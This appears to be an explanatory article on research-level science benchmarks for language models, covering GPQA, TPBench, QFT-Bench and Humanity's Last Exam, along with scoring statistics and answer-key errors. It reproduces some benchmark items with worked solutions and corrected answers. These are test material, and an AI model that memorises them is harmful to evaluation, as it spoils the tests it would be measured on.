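# Research-level science benchmarks for language models

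## What a research-level benchmark is and how it is scored

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track their progress. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks on subjects from grammar and common sense to chemistry and law.

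Research-level science benchmarks take their problems from current scientific work. A trained researcher in the subfield could solve each problem, but no textbook or paper answers it directly. The problem's author already knows the answer, so it is not an open scientific question. Most problems are also closed-ended, meaning they have one final answer, usually a number or a formula, that a grader can compare with an answer key. Physicists and other scientists have written several of these benchmarks since 2025, after models came close to the highest attainable score on older tests.

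### GPQA and why science tests moved on

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, is the usual reference point among the older tests. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they had free access to the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, which is why the test is called "Google-proof".

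Most published scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models, a question entered the subset only if the expert validators answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. One sample question describes two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy differences would let an observer tell them apart clearly. The energy of a short-lived state is spread over a width of roughly ħ/τ, the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime, which is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter lifetime. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, and only 10⁻⁴ exceeds the width. A physics student can solve this with one relation from a quantum mechanics course and one division. Because the options are so far apart, an estimate that is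 off by a factor of ten still gives the right answer.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark appeared, and that GPT-5.2 scored 92% two years later. By 1 September 2026, the top score at Vals AI, an independent tester, was 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Another independent tester, Artificial Analysis, ranks GPT-6 Astra first, with 96.3%, on its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* leaderboard.

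Models may have almost no room left to improve on this benchmark, because the best ones now miss about as many questions as experts dispute. For *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 20 validators, 17 of them with doctorates, rechecked all 198 questions. The team marked seven as unreliable because a validator disagreed with the question's author. The remaining 191 make up 96.5% of the set, but this is only a rough ceiling on scores, since a model can still pick the expected letter on a doubtful question.

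A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, reports that some tests meant to be useful for years remain useful for only months.

Some authors responded with harder questions from many fields, as in Humanity's Last Exam, while others based their problems on research itself. For the research half of FrontierScience, Wang and colleagues wanted subproblems that a doctoral-level researcher might meet during a project and that would take at least three to five hours to solve. These problems are not multiple-choice, and their solutions are unpublished.

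### The life of one item

To create an item, a scientist first writes a question, a worked solution and an answer key. Wang and colleagues required that their short-answer questions supply every variable, unit and piece of information that the answer depends on. This is hard because specialists share conventions about signs, units and factors of 2π, and an author who uses them daily may forget to state them. A wrong key, an ambiguity or a missing assumption is a benchmark error, and it can lead to a correct solution being marked wrong.

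Many authors also try their drafts on existing models and keep only those that the models get wrong (filtering by failure). Wang and colleagues did some of this filtering with OpenAI's internal models, and they expect the finished test to be biased against those models relative to others. Filtering can also raise the share of faulty items. Suppose that 5 of 100 drafts have a wrong answer key, and that the models solve 80 of the 95 sound ones. The filter removes those 80 but keeps all 5 faulty drafts, because a correct answer to them is marked wrong. Of the 20 remaining items, 5 are faulty, so the share has risen from 5% to 25%.

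Review by other experts should catch such faults. In FrontierScience, at least two specialists checked each research question, and a question was kept only if author and reviewer agreed on it. The team chose 160 of more than 700 questions across both tracks for publication. But the reviewers saw the answer and solution along with each question, and it is easier to accept a wrong step in someone else's derivation than to make the same mistake independently. GPQA's validators had to answer the questions themselves. Recchia and colleagues still found the seven doubtful cases, and for several of these, one of the original validators had already expressed doubt.

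Next, a model answers the question inside a harness, the software that runs it through the task and can give it tools such as code execution or web search. The simplest harness sends the question and stores the reply, while more elaborate ones let the model work in many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran Devstral-2 on 500 software repair tasks. It solved 63.5% on average in one harness and 34.9% in another. Two scores for the same model may therefore not be comparable if they come from different harnesses.

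Contamination, the presence of a test problem or its answer in a model's training data, can spoil this step because the model may recall a solution without working it out. Ni and colleagues list inflated scores from contamination among the main problems of current benchmarks. Benchmark authors try to prevent it by using unpublished problems, and some keep part of the set secret. Wang and colleagues published 160 questions and withheld the rest to track contamination of the public ones. Secrecy does not stop a test from saturating, since models' abilities also improve. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, though only four of their 60 were private.

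Finally, a grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, decides whether the answer matches the key. For GPQA, Vals AI uses a program that searches the reply for a few fixed wordings, such as "answer is (C)". A reply that ends with "so option C is right" would earn no credit, even if C is correct. This would be a grader error, which means that the question and key are sound but the grader marks a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct. Formulas are harder to compare because the same answer can be written in different ways, such as sin 2x and 2 sin x cos x. Grading them requires an algebra program, a person, or a second language model acting as judge.

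The tests described so far are final-answer tests, which give credit only for the end result. A model can reach the correct result through a flawed derivation. Recchia and colleagues had a model insert errors into 95 worked solutions to create material for testing how well language models spot flawed reasoning, and four of the corrupted solutions still reached the right answer. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical case in which a model reached 95% accuracy in diagnosis while 68% of its reasoning was clinically incorrect. To address this problem, a rubric test separately scores each point that an answer or derivation should contain. It gives credit for intermediate steps, but the grader has to make more decisions per problem, any of which can be wrong.

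### Scores over several attempts

Language models usually pick their words with an element of chance, so a model may solve a problem once and fail on the next try. Benchmark authors therefore often run every problem several times. With N problems, k independent attempts at each, and cᵢ correct attempts at problem i, the two most common scores are:

mean@k = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ / k)

pass@k = (number of problems with cᵢ ≥ 1) / N

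Mean@k is the average share of correct answers over k attempts at each problem, and it estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. The table shows an example with five problems and five attempts at each.

| Problem | Correct attempts | Share correct | Solved at least once | Solved at least four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
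| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | yes | yes |
| B | 4 of 5 | 80% | yes | yes |
| C | 2 of 5 | 40% | yes | no |
| D | 1 of 5 | 20% | yes | no |
| E | 0 of 5 | 0% | no | no |
| All | 12 of 25 | mean@5 = 48% | pass@5 = 80% | 40% |

The same 25 answers can thus give a headline score of 80%, 48% or 40%. Counting only problems solved on every attempt would give 20%.

Evaluators sometimes make more attempts than the k they want to report. For n attempts with c correct ones, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k for one problem:

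1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, and the fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. In Problem C, three of the five attempts are wrong. There are 3 ways to pick two wrong attempts and 10 ways to pick any two, so its pass@2 is 1 − 3/10, or 70%. Over all five problems, pass@2 is 62%. The shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)², which treats the measured success rate as exact, gives 59.2%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* notes that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

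In one configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a model solved 34.4% of the software tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five. Pass@k is useful for software because a programmer can run tests and keep the attempt that works. A physicist who does not know the answer to a calculation cannot pick out the right attempt this way, so mean@k, or a count of problems that the model solves nearly every time, is a better guide to how far to trust a single reply.

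### How small sets limit precision

Good research problems are expensive to write, and many sets contain fewer than a hundred. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool and asks how far the score might lie from the average over that pool. For one attempt at each of n questions and a share p of correct answers, the standard error is

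SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model answers 30% of 50 problems correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from roughly 17% to 43%.

The difference between two models' scores includes the uncertainty of both. If both score near 30% on separate samples of 50 problems, the difference has a standard error of about 9.2 points, and a lead of less than 18 points could be chance. Models that take the same test tend to fail the same problems, so comparing their results problem by problem reduces the uncertainty. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, the necessary lead falls to about 13 points, which is still larger than many of the leads on leaderboards.

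Repeated attempts at the same problems reduce the standard error, but by less than the same number of attempts at new problems would. Five attempts at each of 50 problems produce 250 answers, but Miller points out that it is a mistake to put n = 250 into the formula, which would shrink the standard error to 2.9 points, because several answers to one question are not independent draws from the pool. Repetition averages out the chance variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which problems were included. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. Reducing it further requires more problems.

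The formula also breaks down near 0% and 100%. For 49 correct answers out of 50 it gives an interval from 94.1% to 101.9%, and for 50 out of 50 an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated benchmarks whose true success rates they knew. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate θ that satisfies

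|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 · √( θ(1 − θ) / n )

The Wilson interval uses a standard error that depends on the candidate rate θ, whereas the usual method bases it on the observed share. For a score of 49 out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from about 89.5% to 99.6%, so the model might fail on as many as about one in ten problems of the same kind, or as few as one in 250.

GPQA Diamond is an example of saturation. First and tenth place on its Vals AI leaderboard are 2.3 points apart, and the same arithmetic gives that difference an unpaired standard error of about 2.3 points. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest attainable score. If the leaders are indistinguishable at a low score, the benchmark is, in their terms, stagnated. The cause may be a weakness the models share, too few questions to tell them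 apart, or faults in the test.

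## TPBench and QFT-Bench: graded difficulty in high-energy theory and cosmology

GPQA's questions are all at roughly the same level, so a score on it does not show where a model begins to fail between coursework and research. In *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025) made the first attempt to measure models on one scale from undergraduate physics to research. Most of their 57 problems concern cosmology or high-energy theory, the theory of elementary particles and their forces. None comes from a public problem collection. The authors wrote almost half of the problems for the benchmark and drew most of the others from their own courses. They published ten and kept the rest private to limit contamination.

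The problems fall into five levels. Those at levels 1 to 4, from easy undergraduate to graduate, could appear in homework or an exam. Level 5 problems could be nontrivial steps in a research paper, though a good graduate student could solve most of them. Writing a paper also requires choosing a question worth answering and finding the steps that lead to an answer.

### What moves a problem up a level

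In one level 2 problem, the solver must find the number N(t) of dark matter particles trapped in a star or planet, given that N starts at zero. The problem supplies the equation dN/dt = C − C_A N², where C is the capture rate and C_A describes annihilation, so the solver only has to integrate it to get N = √(C/C_A) · tanh(√(C C_A) · t). In a level 3 problem on the expansion of the early universe, the solver has to derive the equation, decide which terms the named approximation removes, and then integrate.

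At level 5, one problem asks for the bias of a simulated population of dark matter halos, the clumps in which galaxies form. Bias relates halos to matter: with a bias of 2, a large region with 1% more matter than average has 2% more halos. In the simulation, the matter excess δ in each pixel follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the halo density is

n = n̄ · max(0, 1 + bδ)

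The maximum keeps the density from becoming negative. It also changes the bias from b to a new value b′, which the solver has to find. The problem neither defines bias nor suggests a method.

One way is to add a small excess ε to every pixel in a large region and work out by what fraction the mean halo density rises. Each pixel that contains halos gains n̄bε, and empty pixels gain nothing. For positive b, the share of pixels with halos is Φ(1/bσ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the mean rises by n̄bε · Φ(1/bσ). The mean before the change is n̄[Φ(1/bσ) + bσ · φ(1/bσ)], where φ is the normal bell curve. Dividing the rise by this mean and by ε gives

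b′ = b · Φ(1/bσ) / [Φ(1/bσ) + bσ · φ(1/bσ)]

For b = 2 and σ = 0.5, the new bias is about 1.55. If σ is very small, almost no pixels are empty and b′ is close to b, as expected. The integrals are no harder than those in a graduate course. This is a research problem because the solver has to know what cosmologists mean by bias and turn that into a calculation.

Another level 5 problem, on particle production in an expanding universe, gives the definitions and the approximation to use, but requires a long argument in the complex plane. None of the five models with published scores for individual problems solved it in any of five attempts, whereas OpenAI's o1 solved the halo problem every time. All five models also failed a level 4 problem on supersymmetry. The levels describe stages of a physicist's training, and they do not always match how hard the problems are for a model.

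### Checking the formula and grading the solution

Models must give each final answer as a short Python function. For example, one problem asks for the frequency of a photon after it scatters off an electron, and the model writes its formula as a function of the photon's energy, the angle and the physical constants. A program runs this function and a reference function on the same inputs and compares the results, so it accepts any equivalent form of the formula. It also accepts a correct formula that a model reached by guessing or through two errors that cancel. Final answers cannot contain tensors, derivatives or integrals, because the program cannot recognise their many equivalent forms.

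Chung and colleagues also assessed the reasoning by having GPT-4o compare each written solution with an expert's and grade it from A to D. Such a grader can mark down a correct answer reached by luck and give partial credit for a sound method with a small error. When checked against human grading, GPT-4o did reasonably well at levels 1 and 2 but was unreliable at levels 4 and 5. Nearly a fifth of the solutions it graded A failed the code check, even though its prompt included the result of that check. Chung and colleagues therefore based their main results on the code check alone. FrontierScience and other later benchmarks replaced the single grade with a rubric.

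### Scores and errors in early 2025

The table gives mean@5 for each level and, for level 5, also pass@5.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 5, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97% | 100% | 87% | 57% | 15% | 27% |
| o1 | 85% | 97% | 76% | 34% | 18% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 98% | 76% | 49% | 7% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 86% | 25% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
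| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 52% | 11% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The top three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They had nearly mastered the undergraduate problems but failed most of the research ones. The level 5 scores depend heavily on the halo problem. Of its 55 attempts (five at each of 11 problems), o1 got ten right, including five on the halo problem. DeepSeek-R1 got four right, including three on that problem.

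Many failures came from algebra. One calculation required the leading real term of an expression for small k. The terms in k² cancel, so the answer is of order k⁴, but o1 and o3-mini usually stopped at k². Models could solve the problem when the prompt told them to use SymPy, a computer algebra program. When Chung and colleagues told models to check every step with code, however, the checks disrupted the reasoning more often than they helped.

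Models also skipped long calculations with phrases such as "after a lengthy (but straightforward) calculation", then gave results they seemed to remember from the literature. Chung and colleagues compared them to a student with "superhuman literature knowledge but low intellectual rigor". Relying on remembered results fails when a problem departs from the usual conventions. One model, asked for a particle's magnetic moment, reproduced a known result and overlooked an extra factor of 1/√2 in the problem. On the supersymmetry problem, all the reasoning models gave the textbook rule, which has the wrong sign under the question's conventions.

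### Many attempts combined with a check

Some of these errors vary from one attempt to the next, so a model might do better by trying many times and picking its best solution. This is a form of test-time scaling, spending more computation on an answer without changing the model. The TPBench group tested several test-time scaling methods in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025). For the methods that choose among solutions, a model made 50 attempts at each problem. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

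| Method | Level 4 (14 problems) | Level 5 (11 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt, on average | 63.3% | 29.3% |
| Four extra rounds of reasoning | 68.6% | 28.2% |
| Model judges whole solutions | 71.4% | 27.3% |
| Most common answer | 78.6% | 36.4% |
| Step-by-step check with SymPy | 71.4% | 54.5% |
| At least one correct attempt (pass@50) | 85.7% | 63.6% |

For the SymPy check, the model splits a solution into about eight steps, writes a short program to redo each calculation, and compares the results. In one solution to the halo problem, the check found an extra factor of σ in an integral. The later algebra was consistent with the faulty integral, so checking only that algebra would have missed the error.

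At level 5 the SymPy check found six correct answers and the majority vote found four, while at level 4 the check found 10 and the vote 11. These are too few problems to establish which method is better for this model. Two other models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, did at least as well with the SymPy check as with the vote at every level tested. The difference between single attempts and pass@50 is larger than the difference between the two methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro often solved a research problem in at least one of its 50 attempts, but asking it to judge them was no better than picking one at random. SymPy cannot close this gap on every problem because it does not handle general tensor calculations or the path integrals of quantum field theory, and the check sometimes penalised correct steps for that reason.

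Models soon improved without such methods. In an October talk, *AI Reasoning for Theoretical Physics*, Kvasiuk (2025) presented a problem that leading models could solve by then but not a year earlier.

### QFT-Bench

A year later, leading models solved nearly all the problems in QFT-Bench, a new benchmark in quantum field theory, which describes particles as excitations of fields. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced it in October 2026 in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*. Its 75 problems range from hard graduate to easy research level and cover eight areas: classical field theory, the quantization of fields, quantum electrodynamics, renormalization, non-Abelian gauge theory, electroweak theory, supersymmetry and conformal field theory. Some problems are original, and others are substantially reworked from textbooks and lecture notes.

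Liu and colleagues tested their draft questions on Claude Sonnet 5 and read its responses to find missing assumptions and unclear conventions. They then fixed the questions, which should reduce errors in the benchmark. They did not limit the set to questions the model got wrong, so it still includes easier problems.

SymPy first compares the final formula with the answer key. If it cannot confirm a match, Claude Opus 5 judges the answer. The table shows how much this second stage matters.

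| Model | Released | SymPy alone | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September 2026 | 68.0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 72.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | December 2025 | 80.0% | 98.7% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 64.0% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 62.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 44.0% | 57.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 33.3% | 41.3% |

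GPT-6.1 Sol's 75 correct answers include 24 that count only because the judge accepted them. Three experts checked a sample of 60 responses from 15 models and agreed with the judge on correctness in 98% of cases, so most of these 24 are probably right. The perfect score also suggests that the answer keys are sound, since the model would normally have lost a point on any question with a wrong key.

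QFT-Bench was already saturated when it appeared. Twelve of the 39 models tested solved at least 72 of the 75 problems, and their scores are too close for the benchmark to rank them. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, released ten months before the benchmark, missed only one problem.

### Errors that remain in strong models

Liu and colleagues had Opus 5 sort the wrong answers into four categories. The table compares the higher-scoring half of the models with the rest. The counts are estimates, obtained by multiplying each group's published shares by its number of wrong answers, about 75 for the higher-scoring half and 460 for the rest.

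| Error | Share, stronger half | Share, weaker half | Approximate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 23.4% | 47.2% | 18 and 220 |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% | 16 and 86 |
| Familiar result overrides the question | 23.4% | 13.4% | 18 and 62 |
| Instructions not followed | 31.5% | 20.8% | 24 and 97 |

Stronger models make fewer errors of all four kinds, and conceptual errors fall the most. Some errors could fit more than one category. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna counted only one end of each internal line in a Feynman diagram, which is classed as a conceptual error but could also be a calculation mistake.

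The third category is a weakness that Chung and colleagues also saw in early 2025. Kimi K3 correctly derived a conserved charge in the normalization the question specified, but then multiplied it by the coupling constant e to obtain the more familiar textbook charge. Errors in following instructions are weaker evidence about a model's ability in physics. Sonnet 5, for example, found both solutions to one problem but lost the point for not putting them in a box, which the prompt required.

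Some correct answers also came with derivations that did not support them. Opus 4.6 wrote an equation implying that a quantity called the central charge always equals 2, then appealed to "careful sign tracking" and gave the correct formula, which depends on a parameter λ. On average, the judge found such a mismatch in 7.2% of a model's correct answers. The rate was about 20% to 40% for Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models overall. These figures are much less certain than the scores, because the judge agreed with the experts about whether a derivation supported its answer only 73% of the time.

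### What changed in 20 months

TPBench and QFT-Bench contain different problems, so the rise from 18% on one to 100% on the other does not measure progress. Three older models have scores on both benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison of difficulty.

| Model | TPBench level 2 | TPBench level 3 | TPBench level 5 | QFT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 25% | 0% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 29% | 0% | 53.3% |
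| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 11% | 0% | 41.3% |

For all three, QFT-Bench was harder than level 2 of TPBench but easier than level 3, even when counting only the answers that SymPy confirmed. In February 2025, o3-mini already scored 100% on level 2 and 87% on level 3, so it might have reached about 90% on QFT-Bench.

Scores are safer to compare within one problem set than across sets. On QFT-Bench, OpenAI's models rose from 57% with GPT-4o to 92% with GPT-5 and 100% with GPT-6.1 Sol. At level 5 of TPBench, the best single-attempt average rose from 18% in February 2025 to 29% that June. QFT-Bench cannot be used to measure progress since then on problems of that level, because most of its problems are easier. On CritPt, a set of 71 unpublished research challenges, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* leaderboard is 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

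## Humanity's Last Exam: expert questions collected across the sciences

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) collected its questions through an open call to experts in every academic field, whereas small teams of physicists wrote TPBench and QFT-Bench. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, released the exam in early 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam has 2,500 public questions on more than a hundred subjects, and nearly 1,000 people from over 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed.

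### From open call to finished exam

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Contributors had to send a question, a short, easily checked answer, and a detailed solution. About a quarter of the finished exam is multiple-choice, with at least five options per question, and 14% of the questions include an image.

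Before submitting a question, contributors had to test it on the leading models of the time: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. They could submit a short-answer question only if every model failed it. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, since it might have guessed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test.

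Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on each question and helped its author improve it. In a second round, organisers and expert reviewers chose the final set from about 6,000 candidates. Because many questions were highly specialised, the organisers expected reviewers only to judge whether a question met the guidelines, not to verify its full solution. A reviewer could therefore approve a clear, difficult question with a wrong answer key.

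After release, the organisers paid outsiders to report faulty questions in a bug bounty that, according to Scale AI, ended on 21 March 2025. They also removed questions that models could answer easily with a web search. Scale AI reports that they replaced some of the removed questions with ones from a backup pool. They keep a separate private set to check for contamination of the public questions.

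### Rare knowledge and research reasoning

Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. Biology and medicine account for 11%, physics for 9% and chemistry for 7%, together roughly 675 questions. The rest cover computer science, engineering, the humanities and other fields.

The published example questions vary widely. One is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail, embedded in the tendon sheet of a tail muscle, and asks how many paired tendons this bone supports. A model can't calculate the answer, so it must recall it from the anatomical literature or guess.

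One chemistry question shows a chain molecule that turns into endiandric acid B methyl ester when heated. The solver must name the types of the three reaction steps. The first step closes a ring using eight of the molecule's π electrons, and the second closes another using six. Under heat, the ends of the chain rotate in the same direction in the first step and in opposite directions in the second. The third step joins a four-atom unit to a two-atom unit. A chemist can work this out from general rules, but the reaction is also well known enough for a model to have memorized it.

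Neither question requires the solver to turn a loosely described research task into a calculation, as the halo problem in TPBench did. The guidelines for HLE asked for questions that need graduate-level expertise or knowledge of highly specific topics, and their examples of such topics included historical details, trivia and local customs. The rules also made obscure facts attractive to contributors. A question about an obscure fact has a short answer that is hard to find on the web and that models often get wrong, and it probably takes much less time to write than a long derivation with a reliable result. Many of the questions are therefore not research-level problems in the sense used here, even when only a specialist can answer them.

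The first scores were very low, with GPT-4o answering 2.7% of the questions correctly and o1 8.0%. The screening had used both models and removed the questions they could answer, so these scores reflect the selection as much as the models' ability. Later models did better, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 21.6% and GPT-5 25.3%.

Phan and colleagues also had models report their confidence in each answer. If a model is well calibrated, about half of the answers it gives with 50% confidence are correct. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 89 percentage points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5. The models were far too confident, but errors in the answer key would also widen the gap, because some confident correct answers would be marked wrong.

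### How many answers are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI agents for science, judged about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers likely wrong. It based this estimate on an agent that searches the scientific literature and on assessments by human experts. This approach works well when published findings contradict an answer, but is less suited to answers that rest on a contributor's unpublished experience.

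Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, report a lower figure, an estimated "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public set. Before release, students from leading American universities fully solved two samples of 200 questions, and organisers, question authors and auditors discussed each reported error until they agreed. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems after the first round and based their estimate on the second. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 20%.

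For biology, chemistry and health, a separate review with several experts per question put the rate at about 18%. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the rate would have been 25%, which Phan and colleagues note is close to the outside audit's result. Most of the difference between the review and the audit may therefore come from the rule for counting a disagreement as an error. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the disputed answer with a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed.

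Phan and colleagues offer two further explanations for why an expert might reject a valid answer. Some questions draw on laboratory experience that outsiders can hardly check in the literature. Some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the given options, while outside reviewers looked for evidence that the chosen answer was right in general. Such questions also make the exam harder to interpret, since a model that disagrees with the answer key may have good scientific reasons.

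Even if only 15.4% of the answer keys are wrong, which is one of the lower estimates, a model that always gives the true answer will score about 85%. When the exam appeared, the share of doubtful keys was larger than any tested model's score.

### Why filtering by failure concentrates errors

The first screen probably contributed to these error rates. It kept only questions that models failed, which removed sound questions they could solve but left in questions with wrong answer keys. The size of the effect depends on how many sound questions the models solved and how often their answers matched a wrong key.

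Let e be the share of drafts with a wrong key, s the share of sound drafts that the models solve, and a the share of faulty drafts that pass the filter. The share of wrong keys among the surviving questions is then

e′ = e·a / (e·a + (1 − e)(1 − s))

Suppose that 5% of keys are wrong, that no model ever matches a wrong key (a = 1), and that the models solve 80% of the sound drafts. Then

e′ = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 21%

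The table shows how the result depends on the models, again starting from 5% wrong keys.

| Sound drafts solved by the models | Wrong keys if models never match them | Wrong keys if models match half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 20.8% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 34.5% | 20.8% |
| 95% | 51.3% | 34.5% |

The filter concentrates errors more as models improve. If the models solved 95% of the sound drafts, more than half of the surviving questions would have wrong answer keys. The same concern applies to CMT-Benchmark, a set of condensed matter problems selected with the same kind of filter.

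The effect is weaker if models sometimes match a wrong answer key, either because they share the question writer's misconception or because they pick the same wrong option by chance on a multiple-choice question. It is also weaker if reviewers solve the surviving questions themselves. The right-hand column shows the lower shares that result if reviewers catch half of the faulty questions and reject no sound ones. In HLE, reviewers saw the questions after the filter but did not have to check the solutions in full.

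This effect could have been strong. By the organisers' count, about 13,000 of some 70,000 attempts passed the screen, or 19%. An initial error rate of only 3% would have produced the final 15.4% if each attempt had been a separate draft, no model had matched a wrong key, and later review had removed sound and faulty questions at the same rate. The true initial rate was probably higher, because many attempts must have been new versions of a question that had already failed the screen. But an author who keeps changing a question until every model fails may succeed by making it ambiguous.

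### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, researchers at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, including members of its Qwen team, published a corrected version of the whole exam. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage check. First, outside experts judged each item's question, answer and solution, and several models each attempted the item eight times. Internal experts then compared this evidence and accepted 668 items without changes.

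In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs for items that seemed fixable, and models generated further ones. Internal experts then settled on a final version that kept the question's original aim. They approved 1,143 revised items and labelled the other 689 uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or the answer depended on an unusual assumption.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the formatting or the written solution, which is not scored, so they do not show that 46% of the exam had wrong answers. Wrong answers were still common. Among the biology and medicine items that did not pass the first stage, 38.2% had an invalid answer. If items in these subjects failed that stage as often as items in the exam overall, about 28% of all their answers were invalid, close to FutureHouse's estimate.

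A repaired physics item shows how a key can go wrong. It concerns an exciton, a bound pair of an electron and a hole (the gap left by a missing electron). The original solution confused the energy needed to free an electron, the energy at which the material absorbs light, and the energy that binds the pair. It arrived at a negative Rydberg energy, although this constant sets the scale of the binding and has to be positive. In the corrected version, the lowest state has a binding energy of 2 electronvolts. The revised numbers fit the standard formula for an exciton confined to a plane,

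E(n) = Ry / (n − ½)²

For n = 1 the binding energy is four times the Rydberg energy Ry, so Ry is 0.5 electronvolts. For n = 3 the binding energy is 0.5/6.25, or 0.08 electronvolts. A model that did this calculation correctly would have been marked wrong under the original answer key.

One chemistry question was unsolvable because it gave incorrect molecular masses. The masses of three copies of a protein and three lipid molecules had to add up to a measured total. With the correct values, the total is 101,553 daltons and each lipid molecule weighs 1,501 daltons, which identifies the lipid as cardiolipin.

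The correction of a computing item is more debatable. In speculative decoding, a fast draft model proposes the next piece of text, and a target model accepts it with a probability of

min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models assign to that piece. The question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly below 1, because the two roles use different routines on the graphics processor, and these round numbers differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the formula. The original author was describing a real effect that an engineer might see in practice, so the question was arguably ambiguous and its first answer defensible.

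The table shows how the revisions changed scores on the text-only questions, averaged over five attempts. "Repaired items" are those with a changed question or answer.

| Model | Full exam, original | Full exam, revised | Repaired items, original | Repaired items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
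| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

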